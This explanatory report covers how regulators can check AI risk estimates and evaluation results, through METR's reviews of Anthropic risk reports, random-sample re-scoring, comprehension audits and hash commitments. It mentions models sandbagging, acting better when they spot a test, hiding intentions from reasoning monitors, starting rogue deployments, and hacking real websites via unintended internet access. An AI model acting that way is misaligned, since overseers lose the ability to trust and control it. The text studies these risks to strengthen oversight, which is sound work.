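Suppose the team in the invented example fully describes its test of 100 tasks, including the ten attempts at each, the scoring rule and the 21 exclusions. A reader then knows that 38 percent means 300 successes in 790 attempts, and can judge whether that is a sensible measure. The reader still doesn't know whether 300 attempts succeeded or whether the 21 excluded tasks were faulty, but the description is specific enough for a checker to prove it wrong. If the team wrote that all 21 tasks lacked a necessary file and a checker finds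 the file in eight of them, those eight belong back in the total. The score then falls from 38 to 34 percent, below the threshold of 35.

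## How judgements become a risk estimate

A checker who finds eight wrongly excluded tasks can put them back and recompute the score. Risk estimates can rarely be corrected so easily, because developers combine test results with assumptions about how a model could cause harm and how well the safeguards would hold, and with expert opinion where no test exists. Catastrophes are also rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the estimate was right.

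Anthropic set out how such parts combine in its risk report of August 2026, in the section on misalignment, which is roughly a model's pursuit of ends that its developer would reject. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relayed the company's reasoning. The risk from each kind of misalignment is a product of three terms:

risk = p × d × u

Here p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, d is the expected damage if it does, and u is the share of that damage that the safeguards fail to prevent. Suppose a developer estimates a 2 percent chance that its model has a hidden dangerous tendency, a 5 percent chance that such a tendency would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 10 percent chance that the safeguards would miss it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. If each of the three figures is too low by a factor of three, the true risk is 27 in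 10,000.

thezvi accepted the formula as true by definition but did not know how anyone would measure its terms. A developer can get some evidence about u by planting misbehaviour and counting how often its monitors catch it. Evidence about p is much harder to get, because a model with a hidden tendency might behave well in every test.

### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described four steps that evaluators usually follow to test an existing model. They work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do them, and trigger a response, such as withholding the model, if it succeeds. If it fails, the developer infers that the model is probably safe. Barnett and Thiergart argued that regulators should make developers list and defend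 the assumptions behind such conclusions.

That inference depends on three assumptions. The first is that the evaluators thought of every relevant route to harm. The second is that a model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the real ones either. This is false if the model can reach the same end another way. For example, a model might fail to break into any of the simulated networks in a test but get into a real one by persuading an employee to hand over a password. The third is that the elicitation was thorough enough.

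Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators can consult experts on what malicious actors know, and can work with versions of the model that have no safety training, which gives them an advantage over ordinary users. Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to justify the assumptions for harm that a model causes by itself, because the model might find a route that no human had considered, or underperform on purpose.

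Claims about future models need seven further assumptions. Developers hope to see early warning signs, called precursor capabilities, and to stop before a dangerous capability arrives. This works only if the precursors come first and the gap is long enough for a test to fall within it. Developers must also track everything that improves their models and forecast its effects accurately. Of these, the authors considered the tracking the most feasible, if developers were required to report honestly.

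Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, developers would publish the list of assumptions and its justifications unless publication would be dangerous, and outside experts would review them. Development should not continue if the list is missing or the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability. Barnett and Thiergart believed that nobody could yet justify several of the assumptions, so the rule could stop work on a high-risk system even if it had passed every test. A regulator could also require the list without the halt, and would still have something to check. But assumptions can't be scored by a program as test runs can, and competent reviewers could disagree about whether a justification is adequate.

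### Sixteen answers behind "very low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk from its models. The summary table in its *Risk Report* (2026) gives the ratings in words, without probabilities. Sabotage by the models is rated "very low but not negligible", as is help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. Help with novel weapons of this kind is rated "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The fourth category, automated research and development (R&D), is rated "very low". It covers AI speeding up a technical field so much that it could upset the balance of power or, if the AI has dangerous goals of its own, lead to catastrophe.

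METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines the argument for the last rating. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It concluded from the survey that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and inferred from this that the model could not automate AI research. Because Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, it then inferred that the model could not automate research in those fields either.

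The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness. Five people chose an answer other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". After messaging them directly, Anthropic reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question.

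| Answer | First responses | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50 percent) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic explained to METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, the person had not answered the question, yet Anthropic had counted the response as a no. METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue in the summary of its original review. It proposed a more accurate wording: one participant had not directly answered, and the other fifteen had put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up.

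One missing answer in 16 changes the total only slightly. The answer options were a bigger problem, because someone who believed the chance was 1 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who believed it was 45 percent. The survey therefore could not have supported "very low" even if everyone had answered. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

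The follow-up could also move the result only towards lower risk. Anthropic contacted the people whose answers implied higher risk, and METR thought that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a form. A colleague who had ticked "unlikely" while imagining too hard a threshold got no message, so that mistake stayed in the total. In the survey's title and introduction, Anthropic told participants that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in its safety policy. In the table with the crucial question, it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this framing and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned that people judge AI's effect on their own work poorly, as it had found in its randomised trials with software developers.

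Some of the wording became stronger between the evidence and the summary. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the harness, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* left out the word "modest", which slightly overstated the result. In the section on R&D, Anthropic wrote that the model was not at, or very close to, the point of full automation, but the report's summary table describes the model as "far from" that point.

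METR also questioned the steps after the survey. If AI wrote all the code and ran and analysed every experiment while humans chose the direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but found no explicit argument for this in the report. It agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it marked itself "uncertain" on whether the first point was enough to show that the risk was low.

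METR had grounds for the conclusion beyond the evidence in the original risk report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a field of research. With only the risk report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A regulator judging a model before release would not have months of public use as evidence.

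### What METR saw, and on what terms

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report, some results of its monitoring for faster research, and details of the follow-up. It also shared examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, which METR counted as meaningful evidence of lower risk. But METR received only summaries of the conversations with the five staff members. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it couldn't rule that out. Someone could read the answers and messages of all 16 people, which are a small set of records, and judge whether each of the five had misunderstood the question or given in to pressure.

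METR and Anthropic had a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the text before publication, mainly for sensitive information. It removed nothing, but it also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to exclude from future agreements. Anthropic let METR disclose during the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review was never published.

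Anthropic saw a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. METR then published two versions of its review. The first assesses the risk report as Anthropic originally wrote it, and the second allows for the corrections METR expected. The second version no longer counts the missing answer as an issue, though an appendix records it. METR advised readers to use the first version. If a company corrects its report before outsiders see the criticism, outsiders get a better report but lose evidence of how often the company makes such mistakes.

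### Two reviews of sabotage risk

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a separate document on Opus 4.6 that used the same survey. Anthropic wrote in that document that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR objected that this overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured participants. But it also wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, while the later review says that one of them never answered directly. METR had read an unredacted version of the sabotage report and asked more than two dozen questions, yet it still repeated a mistake that the fifth person's reply would have exposed.

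Anthropic gave METR other details in private correspondence. It had used an automated scan to look for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the training tasks. A basic human review found nothing more worrying in the unscanned tasks, which reassured METR considerably. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than reported. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the other experiments.

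METR had two main objections to the sabotage report. First, Anthropic had not examined in enough depth whether models recognise that a test scenario is artificial and behave better in it. Second, apart from the survey, the company had little evidence that put an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026).

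The practice began with a pilot on the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic (2025) gave METR the passages it had redacted from the public version of its risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concludes that they were justified on balance. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, much as Barnett and Thiergart had proposed, but could not publish the answers. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to keep its written reasoning free of signs of misbehaviour. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions from monitors that read its reasoning.

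Anthropic first replied with a one-line assurance that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. It investigated further only because METR asked for details, and it found that the amount may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company, and nobody seems to have meant to mislead.

Some answers were not tested this way. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer model.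 These figures mattered because part of the safety argument was that the model was not a dramatic leap from earlier ones.

When METR announced the pilot, it acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many claims and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A developer could have answered the checklist falsely, and a single interview probably would not have revealed it.

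### Four companies in one assessment

In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR criticised an argument that the company had written, but METR wrote the risk assessment itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied confidential information on how they used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

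METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal case. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026, but lacked the means to create one that would be very hard to detect and shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

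The companies had to approve the release of their confidential information, but not the public report. METR described this as an improvement on earlier arrangements and reported how much influence the companies kept. Until a company approved that release, it could withdraw without any announcement. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth left. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw, so the arrangement could make the industry look safer than it is.

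Companies could also redact or anonymise details, and METR noted this in the text only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stood by its conclusions. The public report is of limited use to a regulator who needs to know which of the four companies carries the most risk.

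### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's next risk report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the argument still led to "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. An outsider who worked through the argument would therefore reach a lower rating than the one Anthropic published. This safety margin is sensible, but nobody can derive its size from the evidence.

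The incidents also affect how much anyone should trust the safeguards in such an estimate. thezvi pointed to an evaluation in which the models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review, which it started after the events at OpenAI. He therefore doubted that the company would notice a model's misbehaviour as reliably as it assumed. The report also contained bad news about the filters against biological weapons. Contractors had 133 million exchanges over eleven months with the filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An estimate that assumes the filters are always on would leave out those exchanges.

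Anthropic has since addressed the possibility that AI speeds up research without fully automating it, which METR had found missing in February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though the company believed it was not yet twice as fast. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an external review of the risk report. It had not requested one for the August edition, and thezvi urged it to do so for the next.

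### Legal limits on estimated risk

Some proposals would give such estimates direct legal force. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may create per month. In its example, the cap is 1 percent and third-party assessors judge whether a company stays below it. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a rule of this kind. The quantity under the cap is the hazard, the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that it has not happened yet:

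hazard = (a + b × v) × e^(−K)

In this formula, a is the monthly danger from using the current model, b is the danger from each unit of added capability, and v is the speed at which capability grows. Both a and b depend on how capable the model already is. K is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. A company close to the cap can reduce v by slowing down and raise K by moving computing power into safety research.

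In Gan's scenario, the hazard from the last and most capable model would be about 57 times the cap without protection. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times, which would take about 17 months even if the company put all its computing power into it. The 17 months depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in units of hazard. Gan fitted the productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's fitted value, no policy could keep the company under the cap without delaying some stage of development by more than a year.

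The model also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard. A steady hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to an 11 percent chance of catastrophe in a year, and 2 percent a month adds up to 21 percent. If assessors certified 1 percent when the true figure was 2 percent, the company would appear to comply while creating almost twice the permitted risk. Events would probably not expose the error, because the chance of a year without catastrophe is 89 percent at the lower rate and 79 percent at the higher. Anthropic's survey covered an easier question, what one existing model could do, and did not distinguish 1 percent from 49 percent.

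Gan listed what a regulator would have to observe under each of six rules. For a cap, the regulator would have to observe the hazard itself, as third parties assess it. For minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, it would have to observe how the company classifies its computing and what safety research it publishes. An inspector could check much of that in records, but such a rule fixes what the company does and lets the risk vary.

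A second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a rival country that keeps racing. A cap in the leading country then reduces the risk from that country's own AI but raises the risk for the world as a whole, because it slows the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario rather than as estimates of real risk. But if the mechanism is right, assessors could measure every domestic company's hazard perfectly, find them all under the cap, and still miss an increase in the risk for the world.

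## Checking a random sample of the units

A regulator can't directly audit an estimate such as Gan's hazard, because nobody can sample catastrophes that have not happened. The test results behind such estimates are easier to check because every run leaves a record. But if an expert needs half an hour to re-score one transcript, 1,000 transcripts take 500 hours. Auditors of company accounts and inspectors of nuclear stores have the same problem, so they check a random sample and extrapolate the result to the total.

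### Drawing the sample

The developer first finalizes the full list of units, numbering each run and giving its reported score. The regulator then draws random numbers and asks for the transcripts of the matching runs. Independent experts re-score each transcript, preferably without seeing the reported score.

The order of these steps matters because a developer that knew the random numbers in advance could put its cleanest runs on the chosen lines, and one that could still edit the list after the draw could correct the chosen runs. The US tax authority, the IRS, lets taxpayers use a sample to support some items on a return under *Rev. Proc. 2011-42* (2011). Taxpayers must write a plan before they draw the sample, including steps to keep the numbering of the list independent of the random numbers. They must also record the seed, the starting value for the random numbers, so that someone else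 can repeat the draw. Every unit must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. The five samples under the EU's Code give the AI Office less assurance because the developer draws them.

Some transcripts in the sample may be missing. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets out what auditors of companies listed in the United States should do when they can't examine a sampled item. They should consider whether their conclusion would change if the item were misstated and, if it would, look for other evidence. They should also ask why the item is missing. Suppose three of 100 sampled transcripts are missing and the developer recorded all three as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the estimated success rate by three percentage points, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

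The regulator can also rerun a unit instead of re-scoring its transcript. But models respond partly at random, so a different result doesn't prove a misstatement. If a model solves a task in 30 percent of attempts, reruns of a genuine success will fail 70 percent of the time. The regulator therefore has to compare success rates over many reruns, unless the developer can reproduce the original run exactly.

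### How many units to draw

Suppose that D of the N units on a list are misstated and the regulator draws n of them. The chance that the sample contains at least one misstatement is

P = 1 − [(N − D)! × (N − n)!] / [N! × (N − D − n)!]

This is the hypergeometric formula, which is exact for draws without replacement. The fraction is the chance that every draw misses. If 50 of 1,000 units are misstated, the first draw misses with a chance of 950/1,000, the second with a chance of 949/999, and so on. When the sample is a small part of the list, these chances barely change from draw to draw, and a simpler formula is close enough:

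P ≈ 1 − (1 − d)^n

Here d is the misstated share, D divided by N. With five draws and a misstated share of 5 percent, the chance of drawing at least one misstated unit is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A regulator who reads five transcripts will therefore usually find nothing wrong, even if one in 20 is misstated.

The US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos uses the exact formula to decide how many items of nuclear material to measure in an inventory. *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* (Wendelberger) gives the sample sizes for defect rates of 3, 5 and 10 percent. The other figures in this table follow from the formulas.

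| Misstated share | Chance that 5 draws find a misstatement | Draws for a 95% chance, list of 1,000 | Draws for a 95% chance, very long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 29 | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 57 | 59 |
| 3% | 14% | 94 | 99 |
| 1% | 5% | 258 | 299 |

The length of the list has little effect on the sample size needed unless the sample is a large part of the list. A list of ten million items doesn't need a larger sample than a list of 15,000. The share of items that are misstated matters much more, and the regulator has to decide how large a share is worth finding. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency bases this choice on the harm it wants to prevent. Its inspectors aim to find at least one defective item whenever there are enough defects to supply a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly enough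 for a bomb. The agency's approximate formula gives a sample at most three items larger than the exact formula does.

A regulator can also work back from a threshold to choose the error rate its sample should be able to detect. Suppose a developer reports 120 successes in 1,000 runs, or 12 percent, and stronger safeguards apply at 15 percent. If 30 of the recorded failures were really successes, the model would reach the threshold. The regulator should therefore be able to detect an error rate of 3 percent, which requires drawing 94 runs.

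If a developer has made 30 misstatements, all 94 sampled scores will be correct less than 5 percent of the time. If one sampled score is wrong, the regulator knows that the list contains errors but not whether there are enough to matter.

### Correcting the reported total

To find out, the regulator can use the sample to correct the total. Suppose it re-scores 100 of the 1,000 runs and finds that five recorded failures were successes. It gives each of these five runs a correction of +1 and each of the other 95 a correction of 0. (A recorded success that was really a failure would get −1.) The average correction is 0.05, so the estimate is

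corrected rate = reported rate + average correction = 12% + 5% = 17%

Statisticians call this the difference estimator. Its margin of error depends on s², the variance of the corrections, which is about 0.048 here:

margin = 1.96 × √[(1 − n/N) × s²/n] = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.048/100) ≈ 0.041

The corrected rate is therefore 17 percent, with an interval of about 13 to 21 percent. The model's true rate is probably above the 15 percent threshold, but it could be below. If the regulator re-scores 400 runs and finds errors at the same rate, the interval narrows to about 15.3 to 18.7 percent, all of it above the threshold.

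The regulator could instead ignore the developer's scores and use only the success rate in its own sample. With 17 successes in 100 re-scored runs, the estimate would also be 17 percent, but the margin would be seven points instead of four. Part of that margin is there because a random sample may happen to contain too many successful runs. The difference estimator removes most of this sampling error because the reported scores of all 1,000 runs are already known, and the regulator needs the sample only to estimate how often they are wrong. To get a margin of four points from the sample alone, the regulator would have to re-score about 250 runs. Even 400 runs would leave an interval of 14.1 to 19.9 percent, which still includes the threshold.

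*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that machine-learning researchers had arrived at the same formula under the name prediction-powered inference. They use it to correct a large set of automatic labels with a small set of human ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also describes this correspondence. The estimate is unbiased as long as the sample is random, however bad the developer's scores are, so a regulator can use those scores without having to trust them. If the scores are poor, the corrections vary more and the margin of error grows, until the method is no better than using the sample alone.

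A correction for one model may be wrong for another. Suppose a developer reports a 12 percent success rate for both an old and a new model, but the grading program missed successes in 5 percent of the new model's runs and in none of the old one's. If the regulator pools equal samples from both models, it finds an average error of 2.5 percent and raises both scores to 14.5 percent. The models still look equally capable, although the true rates are 12 percent for the old one and 17 percent for the new one. Mozer showed that a larger sample does not reduce this bias. The regulator has to correct each model's score separately, for example when a developer seeks the EU's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

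The margins above rely on the normal distribution, which is only a rough approximation when a sample contains just five errors. For a simple random sample, the IRS accepts this approximation only for proportions between 30 and 70 percent, and otherwise requires an exact distribution such as the binomial. With binomial limits, the corrected rate is between 13.6 and 23.3 percent after 100 runs, and above about 15.1 percent after 400. Both conclusions still hold, though the second holds only narrowly.

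The tax rules also account for the remaining uncertainty by limiting what a taxpayer can claim. If an estimate isn't precise enough, the taxpayer must claim less than the estimate, and if it is very imprecise, only the least favorable end of the confidence interval. A regulator could likewise treat a model as below the threshold only if the upper limit of its corrected rate is below it. A developer that reported 12 percent would then pass if the check found no errors in 100 runs, because the upper limit would be just under 15 percent. A single missed success would raise the limit to 16.7 percent. This would give the developer a reason to pay for a larger sample, whereas giving it the benefit of the doubt would reward it for using a small one.

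### Checking suspicious runs more heavily

Errors are rarely spread evenly over the runs. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the errors that matter most are successes that the developer recorded as failures. These are more likely in runs where the model got into the target machine than in runs where it gave up after two commands. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which they can't justify relying on a sample, such as one that could contain a large enough error to matter by itself. They may also divide the remaining items into groups of similar items, which can reduce the number they need to check.

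Suppose the regulator picks out 200 suspicious failures from the 1,000 runs and re-scores them all, along with a random 100 of the other 800. It finds 42 missed successes among the 200 and one among the 100. Each run in the random group stands for eight, so the estimate is 42 + 8 = 50 missed successes, and the corrected rate is again 17 percent. The 42 certain errors alone raise the rate to 16.2 percent, so the model is above the threshold unless more than a handful of the other 800 runs were wrongly scored as successes. The regulator can rule that out by re-scoring all 120 reported successes. This would take no more than 420 re-scorings, about as many as the simple sample of 400, but the result would no longer depend on a narrow margin.

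*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) used such a design to check an automatic scorer by hand. For the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reviewers read all 23 outputs that the scorer had matched or that had the highest overlap, and a random 20 of the remaining 61. They weighted each of the 20 by 3.05 (61 divided by 20) so that the 23 suspicious outputs would not count too heavily in the estimate.

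Once an auditor understands an error, a program may be able to check every other unit for it. *TestJack* (2026) describes a way to do this for coding benchmarks. An auditor picks a random solution that passed the benchmark and tries to write a valid test that it fails. The program then runs that test on all the other passing solutions, removes those that also fail, and draws again from the rest. The same method could find every run in which a grading program missed a file because of its format, but the auditor would have to start from the recorded failures, because auditing passing runs can reveal only scores that are too high.

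### Rare harms

Re-scoring all 1,000 runs would show exactly what happened in them, but not what the model will do in the next million runs. This limitation matters most for harms so rare that a test may not produce any.

If a model causes harm with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A common approach is to rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5 percent, because a test without harm would then be surprising. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest rate not ruled out, p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in more than 30 cases. A thousand trials without harm therefore allow a harm rate of up to about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 harmful responses per million similar requests.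 To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without harm.

A robotics experiment shows how imprecise small tests are. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robot's skill had to complete 100 test episodes without a safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1 percent of episodes passes this test 37 percent of the time, and one that aborts in 3 percent passes 5 percent of the time. The researchers then tried four borderline skills on 300 new layouts. They judged two of the original verdicts correct and one probably due to bad luck. For the fourth, they concluded that requiring zero aborts could not settle the verdict.

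*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this as a general limit. For any maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The limit depends on what the scorer counts as harm. A stricter scorer that also flags borderline responses finds more events, and a test may then be large enough to measure their rate.

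Developers' reports often lack the information needed to apply the 3/n rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several reports of results at or near zero. One report from OpenAI covered repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. For Google's Gemini, a task counted as a success if at least one attempt succeeded out of five to 30, depending on the task. None of these counts can simply be used as n, because attempts at the same task are not independent trials of the model's behaviour in general. A figure of 0 percent without a denominator may not mean zero successes, since four successes in 1,000 runs also round to 0 percent. The paper deliberately selected results near zero, so it does not show how common this kind of reporting is.

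### What a sample cannot reveal

A random sample drawn from the developer's list cannot reveal units that the developer never listed, such as those from an unreported second run of the test. The PCAOB standard gives the same warning about company accounts and advises auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items. For example, to look for sales that a company left out of its books, an auditor can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears as a sale. A regulator could start from the usage logs of the computers that ran the tests, draw some sessions at random, and check whether each appears on the developer's list.

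Forged transcripts can also pass a re-scoring, as can genuine transcripts from the wrong model. The experts may overlook a mistake, and they will probably all overlook it if they share the developer's wrong idea of what counts as success. Larger samples do not reduce these risks or make a test more relevant. *ASSERT* (2026) points out that more transcripts from a test can make the estimate for that test more precise, but a claim about real users needs a separate argument connecting the test to those users. A developer that knows which kinds of unit the regulator prefers to check can also move its errors to other kinds.

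### Comprehension audits

Records of AI research also don't show whether anyone understood the work. Anthropic's index counts AI as leading a task when a human supervises and approves the output, but a person can approve code without understanding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes sampling pieces of research and questioning the people responsible for them.

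The unit is a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a company trains its models. One contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes, most of them written by AI. External auditors with long-term access to the company choose contributions for their importance, for signs that nobody reviewed them properly, or at random. Bodkin and colleagues want at least some choices to be random so that the results can show trends, and want the company to report the random audits separately. After reading the code and records, auditors may decide that a contribution doesn't need a meeting, but they must still hold one for any contribution drawn at random.

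The auditors prepare without telling the contributors, then give them too little notice to learn what they don't already know about their work. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. At least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. Together, they must know the design, the code and the research process in depth, and be familiar with the findings and their analysis. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in the field often can't.

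The auditors give one of three grades. A contribution passes if the team shows adequate understanding of everything the auditors examined. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gaps are in a non-critical part. It fails if the team shows a single critical gap or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part. In one fictional example, a team fails because its leader misunderstands how a program ranks models. The leader says that the program excludes experiments that stopped early, but it fills in their missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished experiment could rank first. In another example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because he understands what he did. A comprehension audit therefore doesn't check whether a reported figure is correct.

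After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. The contributors or their managers can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals should face no penalty, so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

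The same detection formula gives the number of audits needed. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the second quarter of 2026, at least 17 percent of proposed code changes contained traces of AI use. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code than in early 2024. Humans still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without detected AI use, but in June 2026 their comments per thousand lines on these changes had fallen to 46 percent of the early 2024 level. For changes with detected AI use, the figure was 36 percent.

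Much of this decline reflects larger code changes rather than fewer comments on each one. In the study's monthly figures, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while the average number of comments per change fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers may be less attentive, or the additional lines may need less discussion, particularly as the counts include code that programs generate automatically. Changes with AI use also have a lower review rate, typically by about eight percentage points, but this gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors. Some AI use left no trace, so the group without detected AI use includes some changes made with AI. Open-source projects also differ from the private work of the leading companies.

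The study did not test anyone's understanding, and no company has yet piloted the audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. If nobody failed, the staff might understand their work well, or the questions might be too easy. Even with perfect questions, 22 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13 percent.

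## Proving that a reported test was run on the stated model

Re-scoring a transcript can't show which model wrote it, or with which settings. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) compared switching models to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars cut their emissions only during tests. In their example, a company gives a model safety training that lowers its performance, reports that model's safety results, and then serves customers the version without the training. A switch can also happen without the developer's knowledge. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service between a user and a developer can secretly substitute another model to save money.

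The safeguard that takes the fewest resources is to have the developer commit to its files in advance and then repeat part of the test under supervision. Running the test inside sealed hardware takes more, and a mathematical proof takes the most.

### Commitments and hash trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 256 bits long. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a fingerprint. A developer can therefore send a regulator the fingerprint of its model's weights without revealing the weights. If the developer later hands over the file, the regulator can recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the file has changed.

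The developer should commit to the weights, the tasks, the settings and the full list of transcripts and scores. The settings need their own fingerprint because they can change the score while the weights stay the same. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got very different ARC-AGI-3 scores in two harnesses, and a fingerprint of the weights would be identical for both.

With one fingerprint for the whole list, the developer would have to hand over all the transcripts to prove that one of them was unchanged. A hash tree avoids this. Suppose there are eight transcripts, T1 to T8, and H is the hash function. The developer hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs until one fingerprint, the root, is left:

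h1 = H(T1), h2 = H(T2), …, h8 = H(T8)

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

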